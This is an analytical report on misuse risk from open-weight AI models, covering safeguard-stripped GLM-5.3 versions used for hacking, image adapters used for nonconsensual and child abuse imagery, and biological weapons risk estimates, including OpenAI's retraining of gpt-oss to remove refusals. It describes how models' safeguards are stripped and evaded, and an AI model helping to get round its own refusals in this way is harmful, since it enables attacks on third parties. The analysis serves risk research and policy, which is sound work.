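### One version removed, others still available

In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that an account called Audnai had labeled as stripped of safeguards for offensive hacking. On 11 November, Stokel-Walker reported that another stripped GLM-5.3 by Audnai was still on the site. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it, and Audnai claimed that it refused 7.5 percent of harmful requests. Another account offered a version "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed to have tested it on writing ransomware.

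Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. A general-purpose model with its refusals removed may comply, since its maker didn't necessarily design it for any of these purposes. This could explain why Audnai's second model stayed up, but not why the openly offensive version from the other account did. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's question about the difference.

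The removal probably did little to limit what attackers could do. As with earlier takedowns, existing copies remained, and anyone looking for the removed version could find another with the same underlying knowledge. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model themselves, but that this is quite different from offering a stripped model to everybody.

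### How long defenders have to prepare

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models lag four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier, though AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence.

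The lag gives defenders time to use the best closed models before attackers have a similar model without safeguards. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and Fasano and colleagues report that defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Once a software maker repairs one of these vulnerabilities, attackers can't use GLM-5.3 to exploit it against anyone who has installed the update.

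How much a release adds depends on the model. In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their longest task was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading US systems. The researchers had switched off the US systems' outer safeguards, which are on for ordinary users. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

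The average of 17 steps understates what a large group of users could do, because Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs. If the true success rate is one in ten and runs are independent, ten users making one attempt each would have a 65 percent chance of at least one complete attack. But one success in ten runs gives only a rough estimate, and the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

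Kimi K3 did worse at writing exploits. It never achieved full control in 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. It still scored 32 percent on the benchmark, which also credits partial progress. Partial credit probably explains why Z.ai could report 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3 on the same benchmark, while Anthropic counted complete exploits in only 12 percent of attempts. Baptista and Chen note that nobody had independently verified Z.ai's figure.

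### When attempts come in the same weeks

The correlation ρ describes whether attempts succeed or fail together, not when they happen. Two attacks can have independent outcomes and still happen in the same week if both attackers were waiting for the same release.

Suppose a national response team can handle three serious attacks a week and faces 52 in a year. If the attacks fall at random over the year, the team will be overloaded in about one week on average. If half of the same 52 attacks fall in the four weeks after a release, it will be overloaded in about 3.7 weeks on average.

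Clustering also gives defenders less time to learn from early attacks. In the earlier jailbreak example, a thousand attempts were spread evenly over a year, and a repair after two weeks cut the chance of at least one success from 10 to 3.2 percent. Repairing the victims' software two weeks after a model's release would have the same effect if every attack relied on the repaired flaw. But if half of the attempts came in those two weeks, the chance would fall only to 9.9 percent, and the expected number of successes would be thirteen times as high as with evenly spread attempts.

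Real attacks show signs of clustering, but the link to GLM-5.3 is unclear. The security company CrowdStrike saw roughly 45 attacks with AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike*. Many attackers had begun using ARTEX, a free program that connects an AI model to hacking tools, which may explain more of the increase than any one model does. CrowdStrike may also have become better at recognizing such attacks.

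High costs can also spread attempts out. The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 had not recorded any incidents with Kimi K3 when it spoke to The Straits Times for *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*. Its researchers thought the model was too expensive for hackers to run.

Future releases may bring smaller jumps in hacking ability. By November, Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive abilities of new models before releasing them, and Alibaba had launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Ding and Anderson link these decisions to a Chinese government proposal to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure (*Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). If other developers do the same, GLM-5.3 could remain the strongest public model for hacking longer than such models usually do. More attackers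 would then depend on the same model, and defenders would have more time to find the flaws it can detect.

### Downloaded, hosted and resold models

Abliteration.ai, the company mentioned earlier that sells access to models stripped of safeguards, runs a modified GLM-5.3 on servers and lets customers use it through a browser or from their own software without downloading it. Customers don't need the hardware to run the model themselves, so such a service may enable more misuse attempts with a very large model than a free download does.

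A third possibility is to resell access to a closed model. The intermediary platform that Singh described did this by passing its customers' requests on to Claude.

| | Downloaded stripped model | Hosted stripped model | Resold closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can log requests | Only the user | The host | The reseller and the provider |
| Who can repair a weakness | Nobody, in copies people already have | The host | The provider |
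| Who can shut off access | Nobody | The host | The reseller or the provider |

A host may not use these powers. Abliteration.ai sells a model that answers requests other companies' safeguards would block, so it has little commercial reason to turn customers away. SC Media reports that it offers a moderation layer that lets customers set their own limits, but a customer with bad intentions can leave it off. The company could still keep logs, and if it closed, all its customers would lose access on the same day.

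The provider of a resold model has better reasons to act, but it sees the reseller's accounts and may not know who the customers are. In Singh's example, the operator returned after a ban. But each ban interrupts all the customers at once, so their attempts are less independent than those of people with their own copies of a model.

A shutdown affects customers for longer if they cannot run a downloaded copy themselves. Someone who used a hosted GLM-5.3 because they lacked suitable hardware may have to settle for a weaker model.

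### Six attacks through the same flaw

Different attackers can also exploit the same weakness on the victims' side. The research organization Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox by studying fixes that its developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The attack worked on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and each took the model between 12 and 48 hours, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026).

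In all six cases the model rediscovered and used the same previously unpublished flaw to escape the browser's protections. Epoch told Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and its fix in version 159.0 on 27 October blocked all six attacks. Six people who had each run GLM-5.3 on a different version of Firefox might have thought they had six separate ways in.

The same approach failed against Chrome, although Epoch spent about $100,000 on the attempt. Attackers' odds therefore depend on which browser they choose, and the same repair would affect everyone who targets Firefox.

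Using different models does not remove this second common cause. In the earlier example, a thousand attempts split among ten unrelated models had a 48 percent chance of at least one success. If all the attempts need the same software flaw, and there is a 50 percent chance that the software's maker repairs it first, that chance falls to 24 percent. Adding more models could not raise it above 50 percent. In practice, a repair would not stop every attempt, because some victims install updates late.

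Successful attacks also do more harm when many people use the same software. An exploit for a popular browser can work on millions of computers, and the person who has it can sell or publish it. Others can then use it without a capable model of their own, so the number of successful attacks may rise long after the exploit is developed.

### The defenders' case

Defenders need to see what an attacker would see, but closed models sometimes refuse to help them. This happened after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The Stack reports that Hugging Face's security team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to analyse more than 17,000 log entries, and afterwards advised other defenders to have a capable model ready. *When guardrails go wrong* cites the episode as evidence against the view that open models mainly help attackers.

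The episode is better evidence for the value of open models than for the value of stripping their safeguards, because the reports describe GLM-5.2 and mention no stripped version. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 refused none of its attack scenarios, which suggests that many security testers would not need a stripped version of that model either. The case for stripping is stronger for tasks that the original model does refuse, such as reproducing malicious behaviour to test a defence.

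Defenders have another reason to use the attackers' model, because different runs of the same model tend to have correlated results. If GLM-5.3 tends to find the same flaw in Firefox every time, a defender who runs it first is likely to find the flaw an attacker would have found. Defenders with a different model may find more flaws in total but still miss that one.

They do have to run it first. Z.ai warned some organizations about flaws before it released the weights, but the Firefox flaw stayed open for about two months afterward. If Z.ai had waited longer and given software makers access in the meantime, Mozilla would have had a better chance of fixing the flaw before the release. Epoch needed at most two days per version.

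Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, argues that the benefits do not outweigh the risks and that makers lose control of a model once they release it, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish abliteration, wants a compromise that lets people adapt a model without removing nearly all its limits.

### What is known about real attacks

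There is good evidence that attackers use open-weight models, including GLM-5.3. From late September to early October 2026, someone stole data from several South Korean financial firms, two of which reported breaches affecting 25,000 and 40,000 people. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* reports that CrowdStrike found the attacker used ARTEX mainly with a DeepSeek model, and with GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 for some of the work. The attacker also asked Claude for help finding buyers.

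A person who can switch between models is less limited by any one of them. If four unrelated models each have a 10 percent chance of being adequate, there is a 34 percent chance that at least one is. A thousand people who all had the same four models would have about a 34 percent chance of at least one success, compared with 10 percent for a single model, and the expected number of successes would rise from 1 to 3.4. They would still all fail together if none of the four models were adequate.

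The best evidence of unrelated attackers sharing a source comes from ARTEX. A Chinese-linked group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organizations in 11 days, mostly with DeepSeek, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). Microsoft found another group using it, and Google has seen several more, including extortion gangs. The developer withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that copies are still circulating. These groups share a tool and often a model, but ARTEX works with many models, so its users don't necessarily have the same capability limit.

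TeamT5 found three other groups that had used DeepSeek or, in one case, a Chinese model that was probably DeepSeek. The company said hackers like DeepSeek because it is cheap and has weak safeguards against hacking. If so, they have little reason to look for a version with the safeguards removed.

None of these accounts identifies a stripped model, let alone two unrelated attackers using the same one. This is weak evidence that attackers haven't used such models. CrowdStrike could name the models in the South Korean case because the attacker had left files and chat histories on an open server, but TeamT5's researchers said they could not always identify the model. Someone who runs a stripped GLM-5.3 privately also leaves no logs with a provider.

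Investigators would also need to know about failed attacks. If several unrelated attackers had used the same model with its safeguards removed and all got stuck at the same step, that would be good evidence of a shared capability limit. Incident reports mostly describe attacks that got far enough for somebody to notice, so investigators can learn little from them about how often people using the same model fail at the same step.

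## Image generators: frequent harm from shared model files

Misuse of image generators is better documented than hacking, where investigators rarely learn which model an attacker used or how many attackers failed. The images are often public, and people who adapt a model to depict someone usually publish the adapted model file and name it after that person. Many people, acting independently, use such files to make sexual images of children, or of women without their consent.

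An image generator turns a written description into a picture. Several of the best known are open-weight, including Stability AI's Stable Diffusion and Black Forest Labs' Flux. Most of the versions that depict real people are adapters, small files that users load on top of a base model to add, for example, one person's face. An adapter adds a new ability to the base model, whereas stripping a text model only removes its refusals. Making an adapter takes little data or computing power, and anyone with a copy can use it offline.

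### Models of real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models of real people on Civitai, a website for sharing image models, by collecting every model its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". These models were downloaded 14.9 million times between the site's launch in November 2022 and the end of 2024. Four in five of the models were adapters. About 2,800 people uploaded the models, and half of them uploaded only one, but one user uploaded 975.

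Hawkins and colleagues labelled 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux by hand, using the names and descriptions on Civitai and Hugging Face, to see which base models people were adapting. About 2,080 depicted real people, 96 percent of them women. Such models made up 7 percent of the Stable Diffusion versions and 29 percent of the Flux ones. The most downloaded models on Civitai mostly depicted actresses and musicians, but one uploader had tagged a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers as a celebrity.

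These counts don't measure how many sexual images people made. One download might lead to no harmful images or to thousands. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, and a picture of a celebrity need not be sexual. Uploaders tagged 14.5 percent of the celebrity models "sexy" and well under 1 percent with more explicit terms. However, Civitai prohibited suggestive depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags.

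The hundred most popular celebrity models account for only about 10 percent of the downloads, so users are much less concentrated on a few files than the applications built on Dolphin are. Use of models for sexual images in general is more concentrated. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) found 23,947 image models on eight websites, counting versions and copies separately, whose makers advertised them for uses the sites prohibit or restrict. Three-quarters were for sexual content. The most popular had over 19 million downloads, more than all 34,439 celebrity models together.

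### Images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to remove them. *Harm without limits* (IWF, 2026) reports that its analysts assessed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025. Videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443, but the total rose by only 14 percent (IWF, *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026), so still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600.

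Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that the IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated still images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, 40 percent more than in all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 1.8 times the 2024 total.

Such swings depend partly on what people report and what the analysts find. IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) mentions 491 reports in 2025 that contained realistic AI material. If all 8,029 items came from those reports, each report contained about 16 on average, and a few large collections could noticeably change the yearly total.

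Offenders also share the models. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 adapted models on a single dark-web forum. Some produced likenesses of known abuse victims, and others of child actors or influencers. Members of closed communities exchange models and the material to train new ones in threads, some of which have tens of thousands of views.

IWF calls open models the tool of choice for these offenders. Some forums ban members who try to use cloud services for this purpose, for fear that the company could identify them. Much of the activity therefore takes place on private computers and encrypted networks, where IWF cannot see it. Its figures also do not show how many images came from any one model.

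### When almost everyone succeeds

Someone who has a suitable model and wants an image of this kind will usually get one, and each image causes separate harm. The relevant measure is therefore the expected total harm, as with fraud, and correlation between attempts does not change it.

Correlation does affect how much the total can change when a model becomes unavailable. Suppose a thousand people make these images, and any model they use has a 10 percent chance of becoming unavailable this year. If they all use the same model, an average of 900 will be able to continue, but the actual number will be either a thousand or zero, so the standard deviation is 300. If they are split evenly among ten models that become unavailable independently, the average is still 900, but the standard deviation is only about 95.

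This assumes that nobody who loses a model finds another. If nine in ten find one, losing the one shared model leaves 900 people still making images, and the standard deviation drops from 300 to 30. Whether removing a popular model is worthwhile therefore depends mainly on how many of its users would switch to something else.

A newly released model can also change the total. When Flux came out in August 2024, the number of new celebrity models on Civitai jumped, reaching almost 2,400 a month by December, when 44 percent of the Flux adapters on the site depicted real people. Hawkins and colleagues think Flux made such models easier to create. The timing supports this, although the number was already growing. The increase in abuse videos from 13 to 3,443 was far steeper, but the IWF does not trace it to a particular model.

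### Civitai's ban

In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, citing pressure from payment companies and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. The article predicted that the ban would significantly hamper the making of such images, at least temporarily. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that another host, Tensor.Art, temporarily restricted pornographic and celebrity models, also under pressure from payment companies.

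Users had started saving the models before the ban took effect. They uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, although Hugging Face prohibits sexual content made without the consent of the people it depicts. The uploads equaled about a seventh of the number of celebrity models on Civitai a few months earlier. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) notes that some rule-breaking models stayed accessible even after hosts carried out removals.

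Other models survived through an archive that publishes no content rules. Wang and colleagues saw models move there en masse in April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened an earlier set of rules. By May 2026, 12 percent of the models in their collection had been banned from their original site but were still available through the archive. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) looked at models that people shared on an anonymous forum. Of the sexual ones, 98.7 percent came through a single archive, and 63 percent of the models shared from that archive had been deleted from their original site at least once.

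These studies are good evidence that deleted models can survive, but they don't show what share of them do. Both started from models that were still available, so they couldn't count any that had disappeared completely.

Comparing the two large counts doesn't settle the matter either. Wang and colleagues found only 935 models advertised as depicting real people, while Hawkins and colleagues had found 34,439 before the ban. But Wang and colleagues searched for ten keywords per category of harm and kept only the clearest cases, so they would have missed many models labelled with just a person's name.

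The bans may also have made users more dependent on one archive. If it closed, the forum's users would lose nearly all their links to sexual models at once. But the archive that Wang and colleagues studied mostly lists links to files on other sites, so the files would still exist and users would have to find them again.

### Whether people made fewer images

Nobody seems to have measured how many images people made before and after Civitai's ban. The closest evidence is *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), which studied how often people posted sexual deepfakes on three forums between November 2024 and September 2025. In late April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which prohibits publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Within a week, one of the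 largest deepfake pornography sites shut down after a service provider cut it off.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro estimated how many deepfake posts there would have been without these two events, using posts about other kinds of pornography on the same forums. Deepfake activity grew on all three forums and did not fall below the estimate for any sustained period on any of them. This is what one would expect if people who lose one source move to another.

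Some of the growth probably came from people moving from the closed site, so the total across all sites, including the closed one, could have fallen even though it rose on these three. On one forum, the increase began before either event. The researchers found no sign that the forums were taking images down, so the study shows how people reacted to the prospect of a law rather than to its enforcement.

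Civitai's ban came in the same few weeks. If it had sharply reduced the number of deepfakes, we would expect to see some drop on the forums, unless newcomers from the closed site offset it. But forum images can also come from "nudify" apps, which don't require users to download a model, so forum posts are a poor measure of what happened to the users of any one file.

*It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that people on an anonymous message board mentioned tools and models much more often two months after Civitai removed its models of real people, and suggested that sharing may have moved there. The increase could also mean that people were having trouble finding replacements.

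A replacement also has to suit the user. An adapter that depicts one woman is useless to someone who wants images of another. If hosts delete it, its users need either a copy or a new adapter that depicts the same woman. New ones are easy to get. Wang and colleagues found one group that had completed 914 commissions for custom models.

The argument that people switch to another file is therefore strong for committed users, who organized archives in advance and can pay for a new model. It is weaker for casual users, who may not know about the archive and rarely appear in studies of specialist forums. Stopping only the casual users would still be worthwhile for a frequent harm. If they made a fifth of the images, stopping them would reduce the number of images by a fifth, whereas halving the number of attempts at a rare catastrophe with a shared text model barely changed its probability.

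### Laws against the model itself

A law against possessing a model can apply to the copies on people's computers, which websites cannot delete. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, makes it illegal to possess models that produce child sexual abuse images.

The section on *Child sexual abuse image-generators* makes it an offence to make or adapt something for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. Under the section's wording, someone with an adapted model could be guilty even if police found no images. The offence would presumably not cover a general-purpose base model, since nobody made or adapted it for that purpose.

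Parliament has passed the offence, but on 25 August 2026 the government's legislation website still marked the provision, in the part of the Act called *Sexual offences and offenders*, as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. It may have come into force since. There is no evidence yet on whether it reduces the number of images.

The offence doesn't apply to models that depict only adults. The Act addresses those by banning nudification apps and requiring platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid report, according to uktech.news' *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026).

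Other countries' laws differ, which matters because people can download a model from anywhere. When IWF published its report in March 2026, no US federal law explicitly prohibited models made to produce child abuse images, though producing the images could be a crime. A US court had ruled that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated abuse images. The EU was negotiating a directive that would criminalize creating, possessing or distributing models made to produce them.

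The forum bans on using cloud services suggest that some offenders respond to the risk of being caught, but they did so by running models on their own computers. The UK offence would make it illegal to keep those models too, though police would first have to find them.

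## Biological weapons: rare success and a shared limit on knowledge

Almost everyone who wants an abusive image and has a suitable model can make one. By contrast, few people would try to make a biological weapon, and nearly all of them would probably fail, but a single success could kill millions. The chance of at least one success therefore matters more than the average number of successes.

Bioterrorism has been too rare for researchers to estimate the chance of a successful attack from past cases. Instead, they multiply a large number of people by each person's small chance of success. The reliability of the result depends partly on whether those people succeed or fail independently.

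### A million people with a small chance each

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, asked how long a civilization can last once many of its members are able to end it. His model has two parameters. E is the number of people, groups or states that control a means of ending civilization. P is the chance that each of them triggers it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that civilization survives for y years is

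C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

This is the earlier formula for independent attempts, with E × y in place of N. The median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years. Sotos explicitly assumes that the entities act independently and that the model stops at the first trigger.

He puts today's E at about two, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. To see how far biotechnology might raise it, he searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. The papers listed more than 1.5 million authors' names, about 180,000 of which appeared on five or more papers. If a million people had the means, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of using it, the median survival time would be about 700 years.

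Now suppose that the means depends on one source that everybody shares. There is a 10 percent chance that the source works and gives ten million people the means, and a 90 percent chance that it gives the means to nobody. The average is still a million people. After ten years, the chance of a catastrophe is about 1 percent with or without the shared source. After 700 years, it is 50 percent if E is certain to be a million, but only 10 percent with the shared source, because there is a 90 percent chance that nobody ever has the means. Correlation therefore makes much more difference over long periods than short ones.

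Sotos argues that his survival times are a best case, because any spread in P around its average would shorten them. This is true if P differs between people, since one person who is certain to act ends civilization within a year, however harmless everyone else is. But if everyone has the same unknown P, uncertainty about its value lengthens the expected survival time, for the same reason that a shared model lowers the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

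### Attacks as chains of steps

An attack takes several steps, and people differ in their ability to complete them. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, model a chain of N steps from an actor's intention to a biological event. Each actor has a certain amount of power, and a few actors have far more than the rest (a power law). The chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. If s(x) is the chance that an actor with power x passes one step, and all steps are equally hard, the chance of passing all N is

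s(x)^N

An actor must pass every step to succeed, so a low chance of passing each step sharply reduces the chance of overall success. As an invented example, take ten powerful actors who each pass a step 90 percent of the time, and ten thousand weak ones who pass it 20 percent of the time. With seven steps, we would expect 4.8 successes among the powerful actors and 0.13 among the weak. With three steps, the figures are 7.3 and 80. Sandberg and Nelson reach the same conclusion in general: the most likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, unless there are few enough steps for the weak actors to produce more successes in total.

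*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) judges that ESM3, an AI model for biology, could make four of the seven steps in the standard biological weapons chain easier. This judgement is subjective, and the easier steps would still have to be completed.

Sandberg and Nelson assume that once an actor's power is fixed, passing one step doesn't change the odds at the next. A shared AI model creates a different kind of dependence, between actors at the same step. The thousand-person example from earlier can be written as a chain of three steps that each have a 10 percent chance of success. The attempts are independent if everyone faces every step separately, but if one step depends on whether the shared model has the necessary knowledge, everyone passes or fails that step together.

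| Steps with the same outcome for everyone | Expected successes | Chance of at least one | Average number of successes, if any |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 63% | 1.6 |
| One | 1 | 10% | 10 |
| Two | 1 | 1% | 100 |

The last row assumes that the shared outcomes of the two steps are independent, which is doubtful if one model supplies the knowledge for both. A model with enough biological knowledge for one step may well have enough for the other. In the extreme case, it can help with both steps or with neither. The chance of at least one success is then 10 percent again, and the expected number of successes rises to ten.

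*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates risk as N × P_success × H, where N is the number of attacks a year, P_success is the chance that an attack completes every stage, and H is the average harm from a successful attack. Each stage's probability is conditional on success at all the earlier stages, so the product of these probabilities equals P_success even if the stages are not independent.

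That corrects the chain for one attacker, but it doesn't give the chance that at least one of many attackers succeeds, because N × P_success is the average number of successes. The formula gives all three rows of the table the same expected harm. If the first success did most of the damage, as in Sotos's model, the expected harm would be about six times as high in the first row as in the second.

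### How many people would try

A thousand attempts may be far too high an estimate for biological weapons. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated the risk that a lone attacker or a very small group causes an epidemic with an engineered virus. He multiplied six factors: the number of people with the relevant education and money, their success rate in the laboratory, their success rate in the field, the share who would try, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

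He estimated the risk at 0.15 percent a year without further AI help. It would rise to about 1 percent if AI enabled an extra 10 percent of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus in a laboratory, and also helped attackers to plan. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These are educated guesses, and the 90 percent range for the higher risk runs from 0.15 to 13 percent. Six subject experts and five practised forecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower median estimates of 0.1 percent without further AI help and 0.6 percent with it.

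Righetti's factors also imply a yearly number of serious attempts, meaning those involving at least a month of effort. He starts from about 220 million people, very few of whom would ever want to make one. If those who would fail are as likely to try as those who would succeed, two or three people a year would make a serious attempt, or about five with AI help.

Five attempts a year add up to 50 in a decade. In the running example, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 4.9 percent if the attempts are independent and 4.0 percent if they share one model, so assuming independence overstates the risk only slightly. The gap becomes large only with many more attempts. It reaches 63 versus 10 percent at a thousand attempts, which would take two centuries at five a year.

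The common cause still matters because the increase from 0.15 to 1 percent would happen all at once. If an open-weight model gained the abilities in Righetti's scenario, everyone who could run it would have them from the day of its release. If the next release has a 10 percent chance of having these abilities, the expected risk of an epidemic is 0.235 percent a year. Over two-fifths of that risk comes from the one case in ten in which the model has them.

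### Why past failures say little about the next model

Suppose a thousand people have tried with one stripped model and all have failed, so the model is almost certainly inadequate. Then a developer releases a new base model, and somebody strips its safeguards. If the new model has the same 10 percent chance of being adequate that the old one started with, and the two are independent, the thousand failures are no evidence about attempts with the new model.

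An analyst who believed that the attempts were independent would instead take a thousand failures in a row as strong evidence that the success rate is below 0.3 percent, and would expect fewer than three successes on average in the next thousand attempts. If the new model turns out to be adequate, those attempts would produce ten successes on average.

Risk therefore grows more with new releases than with new attempts. Five thousand attempts with one model have a 10 percent chance of producing at least one success, but spreading them over five successive, independent models raises that chance to 41 percent. Similarly, in Sotos's model, if the shared source is replaced every ten years and each new one has a fresh 10 percent chance of working, the chance of a catastrophe within 700 years rises back to 49 percent, close to the 50 percent for independent actors.

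Successive models are not independent, because each is usually better than the last, and this can make a record of failures even less reassuring. Suppose the first model that can help with the hardest step is equally likely to be any of the next ten releases. The first release has a 1 in 10 chance of being that model. If it falls short, the second has a 1 in 9 chance, and if that also falls short, the third has a 1 in 8 chance. Each failure is evidence that the older model was too weak, but it also makes the next release more likely to be adequate.

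This assumes that some release will eventually be good enough, but a better model will not help if attempts keep failing for reasons unrelated to the information the models provide.

OpenAI's ratings show how quickly the situation can change. The company rates a model High in biology if it could give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that OpenAI judged its o3 model to be below this level but treated ChatGPT Agent, released later the same year, as High. Both models are closed, but if an open-weight model reached the High level, people who had failed with an older one could try again with it.

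### What stripped versions inherit from gpt-oss

A new base model changes the limit on knowledge for everyone. Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested whether someone could also raise that model's limit by retraining it.

Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker who had machine-learning expertise and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe prompts, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without lowering its general scores. They then trained it on specialist biology material and on using a web browser. Most people who remove safeguards from models do far less than this.

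The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It answered written questions very well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though Wallace and colleagues had trained it specifically for that task. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the retrained model did not reach the High level.

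The weakness at finding mistakes is a good candidate for a shared limit. If a well-funded team could not remove it, a hobbyist's version without safeguards and every repackaged copy probably have it too.

Wallace and colleagues had the model answer the same multiple-choice questions repeatedly and took the most common answer to each. This should have raised the score if the errors were mostly random, but it didn't. The model seems to be wrong in consistent ways, so many users would probably make the same mistakes, and asking another copy would help little. However, a majority vote wouldn't reveal rare lucky answers, and one person in a hundred might still get a correct answer that the others never see.

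The study has limits. OpenAI was testing its own product, though SecureBio ran part of the evaluation. Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss but not the rival open-weight models, so they probably underestimated what people could already do with the rivals. Even without retraining, several rivals scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most tests. The result also covers only one model from August 2025, so it does not show what a stronger 2026 model could do with its safeguards removed.

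### Removing the knowledge before training

Developers can also try to create a shared limit deliberately by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. Their stricter filter removed the roughly 8 percent of documents that contained at least two terms from a list of warning words. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

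The researchers tested the models on harmless biology related to biological threats. The filtered models knew much less of it than the unfiltered models but did as well on unrelated subjects. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing material, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). Defences that developers add after training typically fail within a few hundred steps.

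Everyone who uses a filtered model faces the same gap in its knowledge, even if its safeguards have been stripped. In the running example, suppose that filtering lowers the chance that the shared model is adequate from 10 to 2 percent. The chance of at least one success among a thousand attempts also falls to 2 percent. Getting the same reduction by preventing attempts would require stopping about 978 of the thousand people. For a rare catastrophe, limiting what the shared model knows is therefore much more effective than stopping individual users.

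But if one person restores the missing knowledge and publishes the resulting model, everybody can download it. The hardest test used 300 million tokens, only about 0.05 percent of the text O'Brien and colleagues used to train each model, so a determined group could use more. If there were a one-in-four chance that somebody restored the knowledge and published the model, the 2 percent would rise to 4 percent.

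Users can also supply the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, for example from a search tool. None of the defences they tested withstood retraining combined with such information. Success then depends more on whether each user finds the right documents, so the attempts become somewhat more independent.

The gpt-oss study gives a reason not to expect much from weaker filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in the model's training data. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this reduction, and found no clear difference in biology. This is compatible with the *Deep Ignorance* result, because half of a large collection still gives a model many chances to learn a fact, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed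 as much of the relevant text as they could. Their models were small, though, and not meant to compete with the best of their size. A much larger model might infer some of the information its developers had left out.

### Whether hands-on skill is the real limit

All of this assumes that would-be attackers are held back by a lack of knowledge. The earlier objection that skill may matter more than the model applies especially to biology, where the hard part may be laboratory work that people can learn only by practice.

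The best direct evidence is a randomized trial of 153 novices by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Of the novices with access to AI models, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without. Hong and colleagues registered the design and analysis in advance, had independent judges assess the results, and describe the trial as the largest public one of its kind.

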